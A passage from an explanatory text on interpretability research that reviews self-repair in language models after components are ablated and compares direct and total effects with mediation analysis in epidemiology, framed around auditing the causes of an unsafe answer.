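Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, addressed both limitations. They ablated one head at a time and used a million tokens from The Pile rather than a special set of prompts. The Pile is the collection of text on which their main model, Pythia-1B, was trained. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next in the text. They ran similar tests on other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama.

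They defined self-repair as the part of the change that the head's own contribution cannot account for:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect of ablation is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This equals the indirect effect if the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Self-repair can be negative for a helpful head when later components perform worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

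A typical head matters for only a small fraction of tokens, so averaging over all million tokens would mostly have measured noise. The researchers instead focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, so self-repair does not depend on removing whole layers or using artificial prompts. It was usually partial, as it had been in Chinchilla.

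The averages hide wide variation between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads, picked as illustrations, in a model with 410 million parameters. Two of the heads were clearly repaired on average, but the repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head had contributed on others. When the repair exceeded the contribution, ablating a helpful head improved the model's prediction. Another head had substantial direct effects, but these had no visible relationship to its total effects. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% for all late heads, could be right.

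This variation matters more than the average to an auditor who has to explain one unsafe answer. That later components usually restore half of what a head contributes is very weak evidence that they did so on this prompt. The auditor can find out only by ablating the head on that prompt and comparing the result with the head's direct effect there.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about researchers who only want to sort components into important and unimportant. A few heads usually matter far more than all the others, and such a head will still stand out if repair hides a third or a half of its effect. Heads near the cut-off may be misclassified. This reasoning is reasonable when repair is partial, but where repair removes nearly all of the effect, as with the name movers, even the most important heads can be missed.

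They also revised the account of the backup name movers. On more general text, they observed some of these heads copying names even when nothing was ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do in one kind of sentence, and an auditor should not treat it as a permanent label.

### Repair through normalization

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This seemed impossible at first because the model runs each layer's attention block and MLP in parallel, so there is no later head or MLP to compensate.

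The repair came from the final rescaling. The scale factor σ grows with the length of the residual stream, so a real ablation changes it, whereas direct effects hold it fixed. If σ′ is the scale after the ablation, and no other component reacts, then

total effect = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × direct effect.

When the ablation shortens the stream, σ/σ′ is greater than 1 and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and the ratio is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution.

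Ablation usually does shorten the stream, because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one takes away length, and an unrelated replacement rarely restores it. For one head in a model with 160 million parameters, on the tokens where it contributed most, Rushing and Nanda found that σ shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and every time with zero ablation. For a last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. This is another reason to avoid zero ablation, or to hold σ fixed while ablating.

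Rushing and Nanda calculated that the self-repair due to normalization is around 30% of a head's direct effect, although in places they describe this figure as a share of the self-repair. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

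Later estimates of rescaling's contribution are lower. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the response it audited to rescaling, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backup name movers stood out even more clearly when σ could not change. The choice of outcome may partly explain the difference. Rushing and Nanda measured how far one token's logit was above the vocabulary average, which can easily be 10 or more. Both later studies test tasks with two competing answers, where the relevant quantity is the margin between the answers, which is often much smaller. If "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 2, rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.04 to the lead.

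Rescaling also cannot decide which of two answers wins. Rearranging the formula gives the margin after the ablation as

new margin = (σ/σ′) × (original margin + direct effect),

and multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. If a head contributes 3 points to a margin of 2, removing it turns the margin negative whatever happens to σ. Repair by a backup component is different, since it can keep the unsafe answer in front. An auditor who finds a gap between the two measures should therefore check whether it survives with σ held fixed, before going to look for backups.

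### A head on which the measures agree

The two measures sometimes agree. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that take an item in a sequence and promote the next one, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". The clearest case was a head roughly halfway through Pythia-1.4B. To find out what this head is useful for in ordinary text, they took 128 passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, recorded where ablating the head made the model worse at predicting the next token, and sorted those places by the type of task involved.

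They did this for the direct, indirect and total effects. The percentages below are each task's share of the head's total usefulness, with resample ablation:

| Effect measured | Next in sequence | Acronyms | Any later item in a sequence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Indirect | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |

The direct and total effects both indicate that the head mainly produces the next item in a sequence. With mean ablation, the shares for that task were 38.2% and 27%, a wider gap that still supports the same conclusion. Gould and colleagues inferred that the head does this mostly by writing directly to the output. The two measures agree less on tasks further down the list. The shares for acronyms and copying fall by almost half when later components can react. The indirect effect alone would lead to a different conclusion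 about what the head does.

These figures are shares of usefulness, not sizes of effects. If later components restored 70% of the head's contribution on every kind of task, the shares would still match even though the head's total effect would be far smaller than its direct effect. The comparison shows that the two measures can agree about what a component does, but it doesn't show whether they agree about how much the output depends on it.

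### Why depth matters

The two measures differ widely in early layers and nearly coincide in the last ones. In Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect. Early layers mostly prepare information for later ones, so much of the later computation depends on what they write, even though it seldom points towards any particular answer. In the last layers almost the whole effect is direct, because few components remain that could use or offset what a layer writes.

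The layers in between contribute directly to the answer and still have many components after them. In Chinchilla, compensation was strongest and most predictable in these layers, and they most often combined a large direct effect with a small total one. The four-part model follows the same pattern. U comes first and has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of −2. A comes next, with a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0. C has no components after it, and both its effects are +1.

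A low correlation across all layers therefore combines two situations that an auditor should handle differently. An early component with a large total effect and no direct effect works through other components, and path patching can show which ones. If a middle component has a large direct effect and hardly any total effect, later components are probably compensating for its removal, so ablating it alone will understate its contribution to the answer.

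A component's depth is only a rough guide to how much its direct and total effects differ. The successor head is in the middle of its model but works mostly by direct effect, while normalization can make the two effects differ even in the final layer. Model family also matters. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other during ordinary runs in five of the seven families they examined, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In those five families, the next layer may cancel part of what a layer writes, so a layer's direct effect can overstate its influence on the answer even without ablation.

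## Why does the rest of the model make up for a removed part?

A later component can make up for an ablated one in two ways. A backup, such as part B in the four-part model, starts pushing towards the answer, while a counterweight, such as part C, stops pushing against it. Both shrink the total effect of ablating A, but they have opposite implications for blame.

If a backup takes over, the model contains a second potential cause of the unsafe answer, and removing only the first does not prevent that answer. A counterweight was already restraining the behaviour before anything was removed, so deleting it makes the model worse. Ablating C, for example, raises the margin for the unsafe answer from 2 to 3.

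Backups and counterweights also differ in how much they can restore. A counterweight that only stops subtracting can raise its own contribution no higher than zero, so the unsafe answer stays ahead only if another component pushes for it. If the four-part model had C but not B, ablating A would take the margin from 2 to 0, and the unsafe answer would lose its lead.

### Copy suppression

The best understood counterweight is an attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had seen pushing against the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what this head does in ordinary text:

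1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
3. It then writes to the output in a way that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Lowering the logit of a word that earlier components copy usually improves the model's predictions, because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. In the name task, however, the copied word is the right answer, "Mary", so the head lowers the logit of the right answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less. The head works the same way as before the ablation, and nothing in this process detects damage.

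The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also gave the head a pure prediction of a single token and found that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing its direct effect altogether. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

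1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(direct effect removed),

where D measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. On text like GPT-2's training data, this came to 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues cannot yet say exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

To see how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair, they ablated the three name movers and recorded how the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total change. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

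| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Subtracts less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Adds more |

Both explanations of self-repair are therefore true of the same circuit. The trigger for the backups is less clear. McDougall and colleagues edited the later heads' inputs to remove the part of the change that directly encodes a prediction of "Mary". Most backups reacted almost as before, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write.

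### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the model with a component intact to the model with that component replaced. This comparison can't show whether another component switches on only once the damage passes some threshold or responds a little to every small change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore varies the strength of the intervention.

The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the margin for the correct verdict. These neurons are the core. The researchers set the core's activation to

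a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two twins and Δ is the activation on the other twin minus the activation on this one. The dose λ measures how much of the original true-or-false signal remains. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes the twins, and −1 when the core has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

Every ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false twin, and 4.5 on average over a collection of statements. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4.

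| Replacement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation | 4.5 | +0.25 |
| Resample ablation, using the false twin | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation here reverses the neuron's signal and doubles it, rather than just removing it. Mean ablation leaves a quarter of the signal in place. For the core neurons in the study, the dose from mean ablation averaged close to 0, but its magnitude reached 5.1 on some pairs of statements. The effect of resample ablation depended on whether the replacement came from a true or a false statement. Some of the variation in self-repair between prompts may therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving different doses.

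The researchers then looked at directions in later layers, mostly single neurons, and measured how much each contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's signal and γ is the strength of the link to the core. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and the study calls it a relay. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal fades, and the study calls it a counterweight.

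Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One of the strongest counterweights was a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1, summed over a true statement and its twin. It raised that margin by 1.1 when the core's signal was fully reversed.

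To test the law, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch in the response unlikely for most of these directions. It does not show that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. A straight line between the two nearest measurements predicted the new responses better than the fitted line did.

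The models' weights also provide some evidence. The link between a direction and the core tended to be stronger when the direction's input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The link therefore comes at least partly from training rather than from the intervention.

The evidence for the law comes from a study of only one task, which has a one-word answer. The researchers chose directions with readable effects on the vocabulary, such as promoting "false" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for whole models. The law also holds only for doses between 1 and −1, and the responses level off beyond full reversal.

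Rescaling's share was at most 4.5% for the three neurons audited in the study, while Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions. Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping in the opposite signal doesn't always do so, and in some cases the norm grew. The study itself recommends holding the scale fixed during an ordinary ablation.

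### The same slope can hide different causes

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair is the release of a link that was already active, not a reaction to damage. Part of its evidence is that seven heads in GPT-2 small had negative slopes when it varied the dose to two of the name movers. It calls these heads counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next.

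But five of the seven are heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers. They count as counterweights because the study defines the term by slope, and a backup can have a negative slope too. In the four-part model, suppose that B switched on gradually instead of all at once, and let λ be the share of A's output that remains. Then

C's contribution = −λ

B's contribution = 2 − 2λ.

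Both contributions fall linearly as λ rises, so both parts would count as counterweights. In the intact model, where λ is 1, C contributes −1 and B contributes 0. When A is removed, C contributes 0 and B contributes 2. C never adds to the unsafe answer's lead, but B can maintain that lead without A.

An auditor assigning blame needs to know what a component contributes after the ablation as well as how steeply it responds. If A was already suppressing B in the intact model, ablating A can make B a second cause. Components that follow the straight-line law don't change suddenly, but they can still be backups. The study also doesn't rule out components that have no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

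*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides the strongest evidence that some heads do take over. The combined contribution of the eight backup name movers grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers. This gradual rise fits the straight-line law, but the contribution was positive from the start, so these heads were never opposing the answer as a group.

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to the loss of any important heads. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the output. After removing each group, they ranked all the other heads by how much more important each had become, and scored how well the ranking picked out the known backups. A score of 0.5 is expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect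 ranking. Removing the name movers gave 0.94, while the matched groups averaged 0.40.

The method works without labels, so the researchers could also test the eight heads it ranked highest. When they removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their original outputs, the model lost a further 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In twelve other tests with several kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

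### How much repair comes from each source?

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* divides the repair into parts that add up. It uses the name task and ablates retrieval heads, a group that includes the name movers. The accounting identity is

H = D − R − B − N.

- **H**, the harm, is how far the margin for the correct name actually falls.
- **D**, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
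- **R**, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract.
- **B**, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- **N** is the effect of the final rescaling.

When A is ablated in the four-part model, D is 3, R is 1, B is 2 and N is 0, so H is 0.

When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the margin. Release supplied 0.32 points and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 points in the intact model, so most of that subtraction was already gone, which limits how much more release can add as more heads are ablated. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

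*Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead attributes repair to counterweights, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies sort components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* puts only copy-suppression heads in its release category. A neuron that opposed the answer less after the removal would count towards B, so the 0.51 points may not come from backups alone. Conversely, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* counts a head that pushes harder for the right answer as a counterweight if its slope is negative.

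The studies also differ in their tasks, their interventions and the size of the components they examine, so neither set of measurements refutes the other. Neither shows that the model compensates only because later parts stop opposing the removed one, and the backup name movers are evidence against that broader claim. A direct test would vary the strength of the intervention on the retrieval heads and record what each later head contributes at each strength.

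The two types of component also seem to react to different signals. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads hardly affects the backups, but it made the copy-suppression heads subtract less, as a full ablation does. An auditor who cut only these direct connections could find the copy-suppression heads but miss the backups.

### Why larger models repaired less

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that repair shrank with model size across six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. At the same deficit of 0.5 points, the smallest model restored about 0.55 and the largest about 0.12.

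A second comparison, on new prompts and with a deficit of about 0.8, shows where the repair came from:

| Parameters | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Rescaling | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
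| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Repair declined unevenly with model size. The three smallest models repaired everything, and repair fell by more than half between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from release, while in the next two almost all of it came from backups. An auditor who studied one of these models and assumed that another of nearly the same size repaired itself the same way could have been wrong.

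In larger models, the copy-suppression heads reduced the margin less, so a weakening of these heads could restore less of it after a part was removed. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, they subtracted about 1.1 points, equal to a quarter of the final margin. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they subtracted 0.2 points, or about 5% of the final margin.

The fall in the backup response is harder to explain, because the larger models still had backups. The researchers picked out the heads that accounted for 90% of the attention heads' helpful response, and found one in the 1-billion model and 34 in the 12-billion model. Holding those 34 at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30, even though the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Some heads may have made things worse while others helped, so that their changes partly cancelled, but the researchers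 have not tested this. A large total effect does not prove to an auditor that a component had no backups.

A second model family, OPT, provides some support. When the researchers damaged retrieval heads by storing their weights at lower precision, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41% in a model with 125 million parameters to 98% in one with 6.7 billion. All these comparisons concern one simple skill, and their error ranges reflect differences between prompts, not between separately trained copies of a model.

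### Is the model reacting to the loss or to the disturbance?

Ablating a component removes whatever information it supplied and also gives the residual stream unusual values. Either effect could cause a change in the output.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether the damage from ablating a block in an image classifier comes from losing what the block calculated or from the size of the change. Mean ablation changes the residual stream by a vector Δ, the block's average output minus its actual output. For each ablation, they ran a control that added the numbers in Δ in shuffled order. The shuffled vector has the same length as Δ and enters at the same point, but bears no relation to what the block calculated. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage is weak evidence about the block's function.

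One test used 50,000 images and MambaVision, a family of models that combines attention with another type of block called Mamba. Across the blocks of the smallest version, real and shuffled ablations reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on average. In two classifiers that use only attention, real ablation of some blocks reduced accuracy more than shuffled ablation did, by up to 4.2 percentage points in one model and 1.0 in the other. The shuffled control can therefore detect the loss of information that matters. Part of the difference between MambaVision and these classifiers arises because removing any single MambaVision block does little harm, which leaves little room for a gap between real and shuffled ablations.

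Removing all the blocks of one type, however, reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their separate effects, far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks did. So the blocks had been making up for one another, in a way that depended on what they calculated. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring pairs, because controls that preserved the alignment between the two changes reproduced most of the extra damage.

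An auditor could run the same control on a language model. Suppose ablating a head turns "Sure" into "Sorry". If shuffled versions of the change also do this, the model's compliance was fragile at that point, and the auditor has little reason to blame that head in particular. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses matched groups for a similar purpose with backups.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

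Nobody ablates components during ordinary training, so a model gains nothing from being able to repair itself. Dropout cannot be the general explanation. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without it. In the other explanations, self-repair is a by-product of something useful.

Parts that work against a model's prediction may prevent overconfidence. Once a model is nearly certain of a token, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right but increases it greatly if the token is wrong. Removing the direct effect of the copy-suppression head turned GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one. McDougall and colleagues warn that the effect on confidence could be a side effect, and that the head may have formed just to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They also considered whether such heads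 correct a quirk of models that use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. This can't fully explain copy suppression, which also occurs in models that use separate matrices.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* proposes a related explanation for the trend with size. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's margin over the wrong name rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls back. Later suppression may correct this overshoot, and larger models, which show no overshoot on average, may need less suppression. This explanation is plausible but far from established. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers did not intervene on either, and the overshoot disappears if they compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

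Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for backup heads. On this view, each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the stream still indicates that the job is needed, and a later head does it instead.

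Rushing and Nanda found some support for iterative inference. When they fed the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the work were already done. But they saw no repair of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. Iterative inference may explain backups for some tasks but not for others.

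Self-repair may also be partly an artefact of ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that part of the effect follows arithmetically from rescaling, though they had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. They suspect that other cases may also be accidental results of giving a model internal states that did not occur in training.

Whatever the cause, it seems to act before a model is trained to follow instructions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compared four models with their versions from before this training, and the main counterweights responded in both versions. In Gemma-2-9B, all 11 directions that opposed the correct verdict in both versions switched to supporting it in both when the dose was strong enough. The later training changed the strength of these links but did not create them.

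### Frontier models

The Pythia comparison stops at 12 billion parameters, and the most capable current models are probably much larger. If repair kept declining with size, later components would restore little in those models, and total effects would be closer to direct effects. But the decline was uneven, and repair was no lower at 12 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion. The number of responding heads also grew with size, which could make backups harder to find even if their net effect is small.

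The tasks studied also differ from unsafe behaviour in a frontier model. Completing a sentence with a name, or judging a statement true or false, takes a single token, while unsafe behaviour may involve a long chain of reasoning and occurs despite extra training meant to prevent it. That training could add mechanisms that suppress unsafe answers, and these might suppress less when a component that promotes such answers is ablated. It is unknown whether refusals work this way, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves the question to future work.

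## What does epidemiology teach about choosing between them?

Self-repair helps to explain why a component's direct and total effects differ, but an auditor still has to choose which to use. Epidemiologists had already faced the same choice. A drug may act on a disease directly and also change the patient's habits, which then affect the disease. A trial comparing treated and untreated patients measures both effects together, and mediation analysis is the set of methods for separating them. The drug is called the exposure, the habit is the mediator and the disease is the outcome.

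### A pill with opposing effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) retells an example from Hesslow (1976). Doctors suspect that a contraceptive pill causes thrombosis (clots in blood vessels). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis, so it raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another.

In an invented example, 20 of every 100,000 women who neither take the pill nor become pregnant develop thrombosis in a year. Taking the pill adds 10 cases per 100,000 women, and pregnancy adds 100 per 100,000 pregnant women. The pill prevents every pregnancy.

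| Women who would become pregnant without the pill | Cases if none take it | Cases if all take it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | 30 | −20 |

The direct effect is +10 in every row. In the middle row, a trial would find no difference between the two groups, even though the pill caused 10 cases and prevented 10 others. A total effect of zero is therefore no evidence that the pill is biologically harmless, or that a model feature with opposing routes to an unsafe answer is inactive.

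Pearl argues that the direct effect is more useful here because it reflects a stable biological relationship. That relationship doesn't depend on marital status or anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant, so researchers can carry the direct effect over from one society to another. This is a good argument for someone studying the drug, but a woman choosing between the pill and no contraception will face the total effect for women like her. For a woman who would otherwise use another reliable contraceptive, the pill prevents no pregnancies, so the total effect is the direct effect.

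### Controlled and natural effects

Pearl's main example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's own effect, a researcher has to keep aspirin use the same with and without the drug, and has to decide what level to keep it at.

Let Y(x, m) be a patient's outcome with exposure x and mediator value m, where x is 1 with the drug and 0 without it. Let M(x) be the amount of aspirin that the patient would take under exposure x if left alone. Then

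total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

For the controlled direct effect, the researcher fixes a dose of aspirin and compares outcomes with and without the drug at that dose, so each dose has its own controlled direct effect. For the natural direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the aspirin dose can't disable the drug's own action.

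The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is also zero if the aspirin dose is fixed at zero, but the drug does have an effect if the dose is fixed at a higher level.

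Each quantity suits a different decision about the drug:

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Will the drug help patients who go on using aspirin as they please? | Total effect |
| Should doctors encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment? | Controlled direct effects, with and without aspirin |
| Would the drug still work if its maker removed the headaches? | Natural direct effect |
| How much would patients gain from the extra aspirin alone? | Natural indirect effect |

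Robins and Greenland introduced the natural direct effect, which they called the "pure" direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) illustrates their question with a trial in which smokers quit. Quitting reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks, and the researchers want to know what fraction of the reduction in heart attacks does not come from lower blood pressure.

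No trial can directly measure Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but has the mediator value they would have had without it. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a trial in which every patient spends time both on and off the exposure cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and mediator interact, randomising both isn't enough either. But a trial that randomises both can still estimate what fraction of the disease caused by the exposure could be prevented by controlling the mediator, which is often what a health authority needs to know.

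Pearl obtained a formula for the natural direct effect by making stronger assumptions about how a patient's outcome under one exposure relates to the same patient's mediator under the other. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomised experiment could test these assumptions, even in principle.

The direct effect that McGrath and colleagues define for neural networks is a natural direct effect. The ablation is the exposure, and the other components are the mediators. To measure a controlled direct effect, the auditor would hold the mediators at chosen values instead of their original ones.

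### When exposure and mediator interact

Suppose that every patient takes aspirin when on the drug and none does otherwise. Out of 100 patients, the number who recover is:

| | Without aspirin | With aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 20 | 25 |
| With the drug | 30 | 60 |

The drug raises the number of recoveries from 20 to 60, so its total effect is 40. The natural direct effect is 30 − 20 = 10 and the natural indirect effect is 25 − 20 = 5. Together they account for 15 of the 40 extra recoveries, and the other 25 depend on the drug and aspirin being present together.

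A researcher who wants two parts that add up to 40 must assign those 25 recoveries to one side. Robins and Greenland paired their pure direct effect with a "total indirect effect", the change from adding aspirin for patients already on the drug. This is 60 − 30 = 30, and 10 + 30 = 40. The other option follows from a result of Pearl's:

total effect = natural indirect effect − natural direct effect of the reverse change.

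The reverse change is to take the drug away while patients keep taking aspirin, which lowers recoveries from 60 to 25. The total effect is then 5 − (−35) = 40. The direct share of the drug's effect is 25% on the first account and 87.5% on the second. Both accounts are based on the same four numbers, and no further data could show that one of them is wrong.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later proposed keeping the interaction separate. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out his four parts, which begin with the controlled direct effect at some reference level of the mediator. The next is the reference interaction, which equals the natural direct effect minus that controlled effect. The mediated interaction is whatever remains of the total after subtracting both natural effects, and the last part is the natural indirect effect. The choice of reference level is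 arbitrary, and it matters:

| Part | Reference level: no aspirin | Reference level: aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 10 | 35 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | −25 |
| Mediated interaction | 25 | 25 |
| Natural indirect effect | 5 | 5 |
| Total effect | 40 | 40 |

The four-way split therefore removes the arbitrary choice of where to assign the interaction, but the choice of baseline remains arbitrary. It is still an improvement, because it shows how much of the effect depends on the combination.

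A treatment's entire effect can come from the interaction between its direct and indirect paths. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the drug's natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works.

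### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists often express a cause's importance as an attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (risk with the exposure − risk without it) / risk with the exposure.

Suppose a lung disease affects 10 in 10,000 workers who neither smoke nor handle a certain solvent, 20 in 10,000 who do only one, and 100 in 10,000 who do both. For workers who do both, the fraction attributable to the solvent is (100 − 20)/100 = 80%, and the fraction attributable to smoking is also 80%. The two add up to 160%, even though removing both causes would prevent only 90% of cases in this group.

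This is because many of these cases need both causes. Removing either one would prevent them, so they are counted in full under both the solvent and smoking. Each fraction correctly measures the effect of removing one cause while leaving the other in place, so the two fractions need not add up to 100%.

Total effects in a network also need not sum to 100%. In the four-part model, ablating U removes the whole margin of 2, and so does ablating A and B together, so the two effects sum to 200%. When components back each other up, the sum can instead fall below 100%. A and B each score 0% when ablated alone, although together they account for the whole margin. An audit that attributes 80% of an unsafe answer to one head and 60% to another may therefore be correct, but its figures should not be presented as shares of a whole.

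An attributable fraction is also a poor guide to any single case. Richardson and Rotnitzky trace Robins's interest in causation to his work as a doctor testifying in workers' compensation cases, where he regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a particular death or illness. He and Greenland later proved that epidemiological data can only put bounds on this probability, even without confounding (distortion by other causes that the exposed and unexposed groups do not share equally). If the exposure never helps anyone, the probability that it caused a death at a given time lies between the attributable fraction at that time and 1.

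If 30 in 10,000 exposed workers die in a certain year, compared with 20 in 10,000 unexposed workers, the probability that the exposure caused any one of the 30 deaths could be anywhere from one third to 1. It would be 1 if the exposure made all 30 die earlier than they otherwise would have. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular unsafe answer would have occurred without a component can avoid this problem by running the same prompt again without it.

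### The birth-weight paradox

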